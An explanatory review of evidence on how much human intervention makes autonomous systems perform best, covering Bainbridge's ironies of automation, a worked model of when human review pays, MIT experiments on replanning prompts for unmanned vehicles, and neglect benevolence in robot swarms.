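# How much human intervention makes an autonomous system perform best? The open question and the evidence so far

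## What the question means and how intervention can help or harm

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task by choosing its own actions based on what it senses. Examples include a drone that plans its own search route, a driverless taxi, a program that sorts medical scans and a software agent that books flights on a website. Hardly any of these systems run without someone to watch, approve, correct or take over, and their designers must decide how involved people should be. Engineers and psychologists have argued about this for more than forty years. The open question is whether some amount of human intervention gives the best results, and whether that amount is the same for different systems, operators and decisions.

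Standards bodies do not quite agree on whether intervention counts against autonomy. A draft of ISO's robotics vocabulary defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "without human intervention", and treats it as a matter of degree. The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls an operation autonomous if the vehicle receives a mission and accomplishes it "with or without further human-robot interaction". It then grades autonomy by "human independence", which decreases as people and the robot interact more. NIST's "with or without" is more useful for the present question, because defining autonomy as the absence of intervention makes every intervention look like a shortfall, even one that improved the result.

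### Measuring intervention and performance

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats an intervention as temporary. A person changes what the system is doing, and the system takes over again after some time or some event. The paper's example is a car that parks itself while its owner stands outside. If the owner worries that the car will hit a nearby tree, she can step in front of the tree so that the sensors detect an obstacle sooner and the car turns away earlier. She has intervened without touching a control, and the car continues parking. Rewriting the car's software would be different, because it changes the system itself.

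The degree of human intervention has at least three dimensions: how often a person steps in, at what points, and with how much power. They can move separately. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people who each did 20 tasks on the web together with an AI agent. For each person they computed four numbers:

- frequency, the number of spells of human control divided by all actions;
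- intensity, human steps divided by agent steps;
- position, how far through the task the human steps fell on average;
- handback rate, the share of spells after which the agent acted again.

Some users stepped in rarely and late, then finished the job themselves. Others stepped in selectively and earlier, made a short correction and let the agent carry on. Counting interventions alone could easily make the two groups look alike, even though the first group had in effect stopped using the agent.

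A person's power over the system can range from making comments it may ignore, to vetoing its actions, to taking full control. One common arrangement is a human in the loop, where the system waits for a person before it acts. Another is a human on the loop, where the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Researchers also rank such arrangements on scales of automation levels, from full manual control to full machine control.

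Performance can also mean several things, including speed, accuracy, results on an ordinary day and results on the day the machine fails. These measures often conflict, and somebody has to decide how much each one matters. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, suggests reporting the break-even point at which the decision changes. For example, if an AI tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. A study that stops timing when the work is handed in will not count any of that later work.

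Whether intervention helps also depends on the baseline. A person with an AI may do better than the person alone, which researchers call augmentation, but worse than the AI alone. Synergy means that the pair does better than either alone.

### Three shapes, and how to tell them apart

If an experimenter increases the amount of intervention but keeps its kind fixed, performance can change in three basic ways. It may rise throughout (steady gain), as one would expect if the person is better than the machine at every part of the job and has time for all of it. It may fall throughout (steady loss) if the machine is better and the person cannot tell when it is wrong. Or it may rise and then fall (an interior optimum), so that the best amount lies somewhere between none and constant control.

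If an experiment compares only constant control with no control, and constant control does better, performance could either rise steadily with intervention or peak somewhere in between. Showing a peak requires at least three conditions (none, constant and something between) with comparable operators and tasks, and the middle condition has to beat both others. If it beats no control but only equals constant control, the result shows a plateau, which would be a reason to save the operator's time but not evidence that more intervention does harm.

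Fitting a curve through scattered data is riskier still. Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, re-examined a published claim that workers are most creative with a moderate use of AI. The study paired 188 workers' ratings of their own AI use with their supervisors' ratings of their creativity, and fitted a quadratic curve, which peaked in the middle. But 38% of the workers rated their AI use between 1 and 2 on the seven-point scale, and fewer than 10% between 6 and 7. Creativity rose steeply with AI use among the low users and then levelled off. A quadratic cannot stay flat, so it turned downwards at the top, where there was little data to constrain it. When Simonsohn excluded the workers who used AI least, the peak disappeared.

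*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) had earlier proposed an alternative, in which researchers fit one straight line to the low values and another to the high ones, and accept a peak only if the slopes have opposite signs and are both statistically significant. The creativity data failed that test by a wide margin (p = .81). Those data measured AI use, not human control, but anyone who plots a system's performance against the amount of supervision can make the same mistake.

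Even a study with many conditions can be hard to interpret. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper, and ran it on ten machine-learning topics under seven patterns of human input. On a ten-point quality scale, the papers averaged 4.03 with no input, 7.27 with input at six chosen points, and 5.19 with approval at every stage. The intermediate amount of input scored higher than either extreme, so this looks like an interior optimum.

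The remaining conditions complicate that. Eight interventions, placed at the boundaries between phases, scored 4.86, which is below the score for approval at every stage. Three patterns used three interventions each and scored 4.28, 5.03 and 5.08, depending on where the interventions fell. Quality therefore varied more with where humans intervened than with how often. Liu and colleagues read the results the same way, arguing that approvals at unimportant stages added noise and no information. The sample is small, with six to ten valid papers per pattern. The paper also contradicts itself on the number of interventions. Its results table gives 6 for the targeted pattern and 23 for the stage-by-stage pattern, while its text gives 19 and 29. The results are decent evidence that more intervention is not always better, but they are too weak to support any particular number of interventions.

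### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper about process plants and flight decks, gives the classic explanation of why a machine that needs less help does not necessarily do better with less. It defines an irony as a set of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one would expect. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) more bluntly calls it a solution that makes the problem bigger.

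She argues that the designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

Taking over is hard because something is probably already wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. But physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Operators build up knowledge of the plant only by acting and seeing what happens, and this knowledge also fades without use because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the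 automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

The operator also lacks what researchers call situation awareness, a current understanding of what is happening in the process, what it means and what will happen next. Manual operators, she noted, might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

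Vigilance studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the plant instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no good way to judge when to overrule it. Her "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training.

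This matters for the three shapes because taking people out of routine work can improve results on ordinary days but worsen them later, when the machine fails. The best degree of intervention may therefore differ between the two situations. An hour-long experiment with no breakdown would show only the benefit.

Bainbridge favoured more human involvement only in some cases. In one study she cited, a computer aid made the whole system perform worse because operators still made the decisions and checking the computer added to their work. In another, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, and said that a failure that unfolds within seconds requires an automatic response. In other cases, operators might take manual control for a short period in each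 shift or practise on a simulator. She wrote that the right choice depends on factors such as the size of the process, how fast it changes, how often it fails and who the operators are.

The paper argues from scattered studies and doesn't quantify most of the effects. Later work supports the direction of those effects. Strauch's 2017 tribute, which borrows her title *Ironies of Automation*, cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which operators detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) also reports that human performance degrades rapidly when the machine does the whole task and the person only watches for failures. That finding led researchers to adaptive automation, in which the system changes its own share of the work during a task.

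### A simple model of when a check pays

The following calculation uses invented numbers to show how the same reviewer can help in one place and do damage in another.

Suppose the machine errs with probability p on a given decision. A person who reviews the decision corrects a share c of the machine's errors and spoils a share f of its right answers. On average, one review changes the number of right answers by

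p·c − (1 − p)·f.

This is positive exactly when p is greater than f/(c + f). Below this break-even error rate, a human check makes the expected result worse. For a reviewer who corrects 60% of errors and spoils 5% of right answers, the break-even rate is 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7%.

In a larger example, the machine makes 1,000 decisions, 900 easy and 100 hard. It errs on 2% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, so without review it makes 18 + 30 = 48 errors. On the hard decisions, the reviewer corrects 18 of the 30 errors and spoils 3.5 of the 70 right answers, a clear gain. On the easy ones, the reviewer corrects 10.8 of the 18 errors but spoils about 44 of the 882 right answers.

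| Decisions reviewed | Expected errors, alert reviewer (c = 0.6, f = 0.05) | Expected errors, tired reviewer (c = 0.4, f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 48 |
| The 100 hard ones | about 34 | 43 |
| All 1,000 | about 67 | 124 |

The machine's average error rate is 4.8%, which is below break-even, so a manager who looked only at the average would drop all review and miss the gain from reviewing the hard decisions. A manager who reviewed decisions at random would do worse with each extra review. If the hardest decisions go to the reviewer first, errors fall from 48 to 34 and then climb to 67 as review increases, so the best amount of review lies between none and all (an interior optimum). The results differ only because of which decisions are reviewed, since the machine and the reviewer stay the same. Passing some cases to a person and letting the system decide the rest is called deferral.

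Accuracy rises steadily with review if the reviewer never makes a correct decision wrong. In that case, f and the break-even rate are both zero, and no amount of review can lower accuracy. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) explicitly makes this assumption and leaves imperfect reviewers to later work. The assumption simplifies the mathematics, but it also rules out harm from review before anyone has looked at the data.

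Real people sometimes make things worse. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. Even though they chose when to step in, their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. A single worse action does not necessarily ruin a task, so these figures do not translate directly into f.

A reviewer who ignores the machine's answer and judges afresh improves results only if they are more accurate than the machine on the cases it hands over. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) tested this rule in an environmental case study. It predicted that review would start to help at a reviewer accuracy of 93.05%, and the measured threshold was between 90% and 95%.

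The tired reviewer in the table corrects 40% of errors and spoils 10% of right answers, which raises the break-even rate to 20%. Checking the hard decisions still reduces errors, but only slightly. A decision on which the machine errs 15% of the time would be worth checking only when the reviewer is rested. High mental workload (the task takes up most of a person's limited mental capacity) could also raise the break-even rate. So could automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, because it lowers c. If reviewing all 1,000 decisions is what tires the reviewer, the fair comparison is between 34 errors when a rested reviewer checks only the hard decisions and 124 when a tired one checks them all.

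### What the arithmetic leaves out

The model treats every error as equally harmful. If an uncorrected machine error instead does ten times as much harm as a reviewer changing a right answer to a wrong one, the break-even rate falls from 7.7% to about 0.8%, and even the easy decisions become worth reviewing. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) argues more generally that no single confidence threshold suits every field of a financial document, because the harm of an error, the cost of a review and the reviewer's reliability differ from field to field.

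Checking also takes time and attention. In Lijo's model, a defect takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if it slips through. Checking then saves time only if the machine errs more than about 0.85% of the time. Being 95% confident that a machine is below that threshold requires checking 352 drafts without finding a single error. Lijo tested the effect of misjudging the error rate, using an AI model as the reviewer. When the instructions understated the rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Because the experiment involved no human reviewers, it shows how the mechanism can work but not how strong the effect is in people.

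The model also treats c and f as fixed, but Bainbridge's main point is that they change. A reviewer who sees only the 100 hard decisions gets little practice on ordinary ones and may slowly forget what a normal case looks like. The rule that gives 34 errors this month could therefore make the reviewer worse by next year.

The most serious gap is probably that somebody has to know which decisions are hard. Sending the right 100 to the reviewer works only if the machine or its designers can predict where its mistakes will fall. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment checks in the US food-assistance programme in which an AI flags suspicious cases for human review. When the AI caught 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target. When it caught all of them, the number rose only to 21, because it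 could not detect some types of error. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised these numbers to 25 and 27.

Liu and colleagues describe one such invisible error. In a run without human input, their system compared eight ways of testing a statistical model, and all eight gave identical results. The paper passed the automatic check on numbers because the numbers were real measurements, but they did not answer the research question. In the run with targeted human input, a person had told the system to check whether the eight methods gave different results.

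In the worked example, such errors would go unnoticed among the 900 easy decisions. If the true error rate there were 10% rather than 2%, reviewing everything would be the right policy. The only way to find out the true rate is to have someone check a sample of unflagged decisions.

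## One operator, four unmanned vehicles and a planner that asks for review

Around 2010, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began testing how often a planning program should ask a person to review its plans. Participants supervised four simulated vehicles on a military mission, and the researchers varied the time between requests. This is nearly a direct test of how often people should intervene, but operators may ignore a request or step in without one.

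### The mission and the division of work

*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes the simulation, called OPS-USERS. One person was responsible for a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. Hidden targets, each friendly, hostile or unknown, moved around the area. The job was to find as many as possible, track the hostile and unknown ones, and destroy the hostile ones.

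The vehicles divided the work among themselves by a kind of auction. Each vehicle's bid for a task was the amount that task would add to the score of its own plan. Neighbouring vehicles then exchanged bids, the highest bidder took each task, and the process repeated until no two vehicles held the same task. With four vehicles and ten tasks, this took less than a second.

A vehicle with time to spare searched for new targets. It chose the path most likely to reveal one, but looked only four waypoints ahead because the computation grows exponentially with path length. It could therefore keep searching nearby ground while a distant part of the map went unexplored. The operator could correct this by clicking on a neglected area to create a search task, but the auction decided which vehicle went there.

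The operator decided which tasks belonged in the overall plan. When the program had a better plan, a button turned green and a sound played. Pressing the button opened a screen that compared the current plan with the proposed one. She could accept the proposal, drag in extra tasks to see if they fit, or keep the current plan. Meanwhile, the vehicles followed the last plan she had approved. She was on the loop for movement and local searching, but in the loop for new task lists and for weapons, since the armed drone could not fire without her approval. She also had to identify each target as it turned up and answer text messages from a simulated command centre.

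The program could produce an improved plan about every ten seconds. The researchers held these plans back and prompted the operator every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, or about 20, 13 or 5 times in a ten-minute session. Each participant trained for about half an hour and then did one session at each interval, in varying order.

### Operators who followed the prompts and operators who ignored them

The first results suggested that frequent prompting does harm. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) found in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* that rapid replanning could raise the operator's workload and ultimately worsen the whole system's performance.

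Only nine of the 31 participants reliably reviewed plans when the program prompted them. The researchers called these nine "consenters" because they consented to the timing of the reviews, though they changed about 30% of the plans they reviewed. The other 22 ignored the prompts all or some of the time, and as a group they performed worse. Operators who ignored the prompts and forced rapid replans of their own also increased their workload.

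The study doesn't show that ignoring the prompts caused the poor results, because nobody assigned people to follow or ignore them. The consenters played more video games than average and none had military experience. Participants who did have military experience tended to dislike unmanned vehicles. Someone who is quick with a game-like interface may find it easier both to keep up with the prompts and to find targets, so following the prompts may be partly a sign of skill.

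### Comparison with an obedient operator

Cummings, How and colleagues used the same nine people to test whether human judgement improved on the planner. For comparison, one person played a "perfectly obedient" operator in 27 sessions, nine at each interval. This person opened the comparison screen at every prompt, accepted whatever plan it showed and never created a search task unprompted.

The nine consenters covered up to 30% more area than the obedient operator. They were clearly ahead when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, but not at 120 seconds (p = .411). At every interval they also found more than 20% more targets, and up to 50% more. Cummings and colleagues suggest that people were better at judging where to look next and when to return to an area, so each stretch of searching yielded more.

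However, the consenters made no measurable difference to tracking, or to the number of hostile targets destroyed (p = .974). The planner kept track of targets 79–99% of the time. Once the operator had marked a target as hostile, the armed drone followed it by a simple rule until she gave the order to fire. This fits the idea of a break-even error rate, because a planner that looks four waypoints ahead leaves a lot to correct in search but very little in tracking.

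It is less clear which human actions produced the gain. Unlike the consenters, the obedient operator never edited a plan or added search tasks. Adding search tasks is the more direct remedy for a short-sighted search and may account for much of the improvement. So the result does not show that 30%, the share of plans these nine people changed, is the right amount, also because no group changed 10% or 60% for comparison.

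The nine were also unusual in that they had followed the procedure and outperformed everyone else, which is why Cummings and colleagues analysed them alone. The paper does not compare the other 22 with the obedient operator, so the average participant may have gained much less than 50%, or nothing. The 50% figure is better evidence of what a cooperative and skilled operator can add than of what a typical one would.

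The baseline has problems too. All 27 obedient sessions came from one person, so they don't show how much obedient operators vary. This person usually responded in under half a second, too fast to have read the plans. And although the paper at one point describes the baseline as the automation "left alone", a human still approved every missile launch. The experiment therefore compares more human judgement with less, and doesn't show what would have happened with none.

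### Operators who set their own interval

In the first experiment, at least a third of the operators ignored the prompts, and about 35% found the planner frustrating. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) therefore let operators set the interval between prompts to anything from 1 to 360 seconds, or turn the prompts off. Each of 29 people did three 15-minute sessions, 87 in total, with the interval initially set to 30, 45 or 120 seconds. All of them had used the simulation before, but without this control.

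Operators moved the dial in 54 of the 87 trials. Those who moved it did so an average of about 2.5 times per session.

| Starting interval | Operators who never moved the dial (of 29) | Average interval over the session, mean (median) | Final interval, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 | 65 s (30 s) | 71 s |
| 45 seconds | 13 | 70 s (45 s) | 81 s |
| 120 seconds | 8 | 102 s (93 s) | 94 s |

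The averages exclude the few trials in which an operator turned the prompts off. On average, operators lengthened the interval when it started at 30 or 45 seconds and shortened it when it started at 120 seconds, but they did not converge on the same interval. Clare and colleagues call this a framing effect, meaning that the first setting influenced what operators later chose. Much of it may be inertia, since 12 or 13 of the 29 operators never changed the interval when it started at 30 or 45 seconds.

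Performance also differed by starting interval. Operators who started at 30 seconds found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time. Those who started at 45 seconds destroyed the most hostile targets. The area covered did not differ significantly (p = .214).

The average interval that operators chose, however, did not correlate with any measure of performance. Those who spent most of the session near 45 seconds did no better than the others, which suggests that 45 seconds is not simply the best interval. Being able to choose the interval did not improve overall performance either, but it may have evened out the workload. In the earlier experiment, shorter intervals had made operators busier, but here neither their measured busy time nor their own ratings of workload differed between the three starting intervals. Clare and colleagues consider that a benefit in itself, because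 it could help operators avoid overload.

### How far this shows an interior optimum

These experiments give reasonable support to the view that asking for review every 30 seconds is too often. In the 2012 experiment, operators who started at 30 seconds did worst on two important measures. In the earlier experiment, the nine consenters covered less area and found fewer targets at 30 seconds than at 120 (p = .002 and p = .046). A quick reading would also suggest that 120 seconds is too seldom and 45 seconds is about right.

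There is much less evidence that 120 seconds is too long. The consenters did equally well at 45 and 120 seconds, both in area covered (p = .355) and in targets found (p = .891), so their performance levelled off rather than peaking. In the 2012 experiment, the 45- and 120-second starts also did about equally well on targets found and time tracked. Only the number of hostile targets destroyed peaked at 45 seconds, and that measure had not varied with the interval in the earlier experiment (p = .272).

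Three intervals are too few to show where performance peaks, if it does. The peak could be at 60 or 90 seconds, or performance might keep rising beyond 120. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, also explains that the operator could neither take full manual control nor switch the system to fully automatic. All the data therefore come from somewhere between no intervention and constant control.

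The obedient operator's results can't supply the missing end, because they differ from the others in more than how often the operator reviewed plans. Accepting every plan gave poor results, reviewing at a moderate pace gave good ones, and reviewing every 30 seconds gave somewhat worse ones. This looks like a rise and a fall, but the two steps change different things. Going from obedience to review gives the operator more influence over the plan, while going from 120 seconds to 30 changes how often she hears from the planner. Even at 30 seconds, the consenters did better than the obedient operator did at that interval.

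A bigger difficulty is that counting prompts doesn't measure intervention, since an operator may glance at a plan and accept it, or rewrite half of it without any prompt. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, reports that even the consenters could not wait the full 120 seconds to replan, so the conditions differed less in actual replanning than in their prompt intervals. In the 2012 experiment, the average time between actual replans did not differ significantly between the three starting intervals (p = .466), although operators who started at 120 seconds varied more among themselves.

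It is unclear why performance differed between starting intervals, since the interval had no detectable effect on how often people replanned on average or on how busy they were. The alerts may have distracted operators even when they did not respond. The first few minutes may matter most, because targets found early leave more time for tracking. The difference may also have come from the scenarios. Clare and colleagues describe the three scenarios as different but similar in difficulty, and do not report whether each starting interval always came with the same one. If it did, an awkward arrangement of targets in one scenario could produce the same pattern.

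The interval can also change results without affecting the human at all. The obedient operator's vehicles covered more area as the interval grew longer. Cummings, How and colleagues think this happened because new tracking and attack tasks had to wait for the next replan, which left the vehicles more spare time to search. The obedient operator made no decisions about the plans, so mental overload can hardly explain the improvement. Some of the apparent cost of frequent prompting may thus come from the way the planner schedules its work. (Some robot swarms also do better if the operator waits before giving a command.)

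The best rate of replanning also depends on the goal of the mission. In an earlier report on operators who could adjust the prompts, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere and Clare (2010) found that more replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well. A commander who cares mostly about destroying hostile targets would therefore want more replanning than one who cares mostly about knowing where everything is.

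### The 70% threshold

The researchers measured workload by utilisation, the percentage of a session that the operator spent on tasks. They counted time spent creating search tasks, identifying targets, approving launches, exchanging messages and reviewing plans. They did not count time spent just watching the map, so an operator with a utilisation of 50% may have been monitoring the vehicles during the other half.

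Cummings and colleagues take 70% as the level above which performance can drop significantly, citing two earlier works. Schmidt's 1978 analysis of air traffic controllers' workload treats the controller's tasks as a queue, and a later study by Cummings and Nehme models how workload affects people supervising networks. These experiments did not test the 70% figure by deliberately putting people above and below it.

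Queueing theory does explain why delays might become a problem somewhere in that region. In the simplest model, tasks arrive at random, vary randomly in length and go to one person who handles them one at a time. If that person is busy a fraction u of the time, a new task waits on average u/(1 − u) times as long as a typical task takes. At 44% utilisation the wait is about 0.8 task-lengths, at 70% about 2.3 and at 90% it is 9. The wait grows faster as utilisation rises, and on a mission with moving targets a late decision may be useless. But the increase is smooth, with no jump at 70%. Where the delay becomes unacceptable depends on how long the tasks can wait, so a threshold that works for air traffic control may not suit a search mission.

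In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings simulate an operator whose attention varies gradually with utilisation, and use that relation to predict how workload affects the system's performance. A designer who wants to know how many prompts an operator can handle would probably learn more from this relation than from a single cut-off.

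The nine consenters had an average utilisation of 44%, far below the 70% threshold, and their utilisation did not differ significantly between the intervals (p = .080). If that threshold is roughly right, they were not overloaded at 30 seconds, and something else must explain why they did worse at that interval. Overload is a more plausible explanation for the participants who ignored the prompts and forced extra replans.

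Hart used the same simulation to test whether performance falls when operators have too little to do. Psychologists often plot performance against workload as an inverted U, with poor results at both extremes. To create a low workload, Hart slowed the vehicles tenfold, extended the session to four hours, hid only four targets and prompted participants every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

She could not test this as planned because the participants made work for themselves. The mission required them to be busy for only 1.9% of the time on average, but the 30 people with complete data were busy for 11.4% of it, regardless of how often the program prompted them. They replanned without being asked, created their own search tasks and edited targets they had already identified. When she plotted their scores against utilisation, the points were too scattered to confirm an inverted U.

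There was some sign that the extra activity paid off. Busier participants found targets sooner and in greater numbers and also did better at destroying hostile ones, though utilisation explained only about a quarter of the variation in target finding. The same activity interfered with the planner's tracking. Maere and Clare had found the same trade-off at a much faster pace, which makes it more believable than either result would be alone. It also suggests that an operator with time on her hands will intervene more than the designer intended, and that this can help one part of the mission while it harms another. (Boredom and overload as mental states are the subject of a later section.)

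### Later experiments with the same planner

The MIT group later gave operators more ways to influence the planner. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let the operator change the planner's objective function, the formula it uses to score plans. She could tell the planner to give more weight to searching, for example, instead of correcting one plan after another.

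Clare's thesis analyses an experiment of this kind, in which 30 people each flew two 20-minute missions. The program alerted the operator whenever it had a plan at least 5% better than the current one, rather than at a fixed interval. Clare grouped the 60 missions by the area they covered and compared the 11 best with the 26 worst. In the best missions, operators replanned more often (p = .003), spent less time on each replan (p = .022) and created more search tasks (p < .001). Their utilisation was not significantly higher.

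This seems to conflict with the 2010 finding that rapid replanning hurts performance, most likely because the effort each intervention takes matters as well as the number of interventions. An operator who needs five seconds to judge a plan can review three times as many as one who needs fifteen, for the same total effort. In Clare's computer model of the system, which uses similar reasoning, more interventions give the planner more guidance but also raise the operator's workload, and beyond some point a higher workload makes each intervention less effective. Such a model can produce a best rate of intervention between the extremes, but that rate would depend on the operator's speed and the design of the screen, so the best interval measured for one group could be wrong for another.

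The comparison shows only a correlation, because Clare sorted the missions by their results and then looked for differences in how operators behaved. When he ranked the missions by targets found instead of area covered, he found no significant differences in behaviour. Frequent, quick replanning may therefore help operators cover more area without helping them find more targets.

He also found that operators in the best missions were less satisfied with the planner's proposals, which he takes as a sign of lower trust. This led to a better test, in which he varied operators' initial trust and measured the result. People who often played video games tended to trust the planner too much, and the system performed 10% better with gamers Clare had primed to begin with lower trust than with gamers primed to trust the planner more. In the 2010 experiment, gamers had done well because they cooperated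 with the planner. Both findings can be true if the best operators look at the planner's proposals when it offers them but do not assume they are good.

There is little evidence from outside the simulator. *Mixed-Initiative Strategies for Real-time Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) describes outdoor flights with several vehicles and a scheduling system shared between a person and a computer. The flights showed how vehicle failures and uncertain surroundings affect such a system, but did not test prompting intervals. Nobody seems to have repeated the interval experiments with a newer planner, and the follow-ups described here all come from the same laboratory.

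A newer planner could well change the result. Clare notes that the search in OPS-USERS improves with either a human who directs the vehicles to neglected areas or a central algorithm that plans the search over the whole map. Both compensate for the planner's short planning horizon. If the algorithm removes most of that weakness, the operator has less to add, and the 50% gain in targets found could shrink even if she works as well as before.

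## Robot swarms and the timing and strength of human commands

The operator in the MIT simulation had four vehicles and could follow each one on the map. A robot swarm may contain dozens of simple robots and has no central planner, so steering them one at a time is impractical. Instead, the operator gives the group a command and waits for it to take effect. Swarm researchers have varied when a person gives a command and how strongly it acts, whereas the experiments on prompting intervals varied how often the machine prompted a person.

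### How local rules produce a group, and how a command disturbs it

Each robot in a swarm follows a few rules about its neighbours, such as keeping a certain distance from them and turning the way they turn. No robot has information about what the whole group is doing, yet the group can flock, spread out or gather at one point. It also keeps working when some robots fail.

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, simulated 40 robots that could each sense neighbours within four metres. The operator broadcast a heading, and each robot followed it with a random error, as a real robot might if its estimate of its own orientation were inaccurate. Every two seconds, each robot changed its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours'. After enough rounds, the robots that were still in contact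 all moved in the same direction.

A new heading command introduces new errors, and the robots must again average their headings with one another until they agree. Until then, they move in different directions, and a robot that drifts out of sensing range can no longer average its heading with the others. An operator who keeps sending corrections can therefore split the swarm. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) describes a swarm that split when the operator sent it to a new goal as soon as that goal arose. Only four robots reached the goal, whereas all of them did when the operator waited.

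### Neglect benevolence

Robots that work independently usually do worse the longer the operator ignores them. Some systems instead do better if the operator waits before giving a command, an effect Walker and colleagues named neglect benevolence.

Sycara's formal definition uses a system's dynamics, a desired goal, a measure of performance such as time to the goal, and one human command. A state of the system is neglect benevolent if giving the command in that state makes performance worse than waiting would. A system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

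Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues proved in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014) that the effect exists for a class of linear systems, and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to intervene. Sycara, a co-author, describes the class as all stable linear time-invariant systems. Roughly, such a system settles down when left alone, and its rate of change is a weighted sum of its current state and the input, with fixed weights. Averaging with neighbours can be written in this form if each robot keeps the same neighbours.

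One robot on a line is enough to show the effect. Its position x starts at 0, and it closes the gap to its current goal g at rate 1:

dx/dt = g − x.

The first goal is 10, so without any intervention x = 10(1 − e^(−t)). At time 0 the operator learns that the robot should go to 5 instead, to within 0.1. If she gives the new command at once, the gap shrinks as 5e^(−t) and falls to 0.1 after ln 50, or about 3.9 time units. If she waits, the robot keeps heading for 10 and moves faster than it would towards 5, because 10 is further away. It reaches 4.9 at time 0.67. If she gives the command then, the robot is already close enough to the new goal and stays within 0.1 of it.

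| Time of command | Position at that time | Time at which the robot reaches the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.67 | 4.9 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 5.6 |

The operator intervenes exactly once in every row, so a count of interventions would miss the effect entirely.

Waiting helps here because the old goal lies beyond the new one in the same direction. If the new goal were −5, the robot would move further from it during any delay, so the best policy would be to command at once. This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that such systems have some states in which waiting helps. Waiting may not help in most cases, or for the particular command an operator wants to give.

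The benefit also depends on the robot's control rule. This robot slows down as it approaches any goal, and the operator avoids the slow approach by leaving a more distant goal in place for a while. If the robot drove at full speed until it was close to the goal, the operator would have much less reason to wait.

Commanding too late is riskier than commanding too early. In this example, a command that comes too early never takes longer than 3.9 units, but a late one can take arbitrarily long. Waiting beats an immediate command only if the operator acts before about 1.1. An operator who can't judge the moment precisely would be sensible to err on the early side.

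With many robots, the path to the old formation will rarely pass exactly through the new one, so the gain from waiting is likely to be smaller than in the example, but it can still matter. In a simulation of robots changing formation in a room, Sycara compares a command given after 10.0 seconds, which was too early, with one given at the optimal time of 20.6 seconds. She also reports that a swarm can meet some deadlines only if the operator delays the command. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Thome, 2014), a student project, demonstrated the principle on physical robots that switched from a square to a line.

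### Whether people find the right moment

Walker and colleagues had 21 people guide the 40 robots around a field to find 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only if six robots detected it at the same time, so a scattered swarm was of little use. Each person did the task three times: without delay, with a ten-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

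| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading commands per session | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

The connectivity figure is zero when the swarm has split and rises as the robots become better connected. The delay made operators wait to see what a command had done, so they gave fewer commands and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues see this as considerable support for neglect benevolence.

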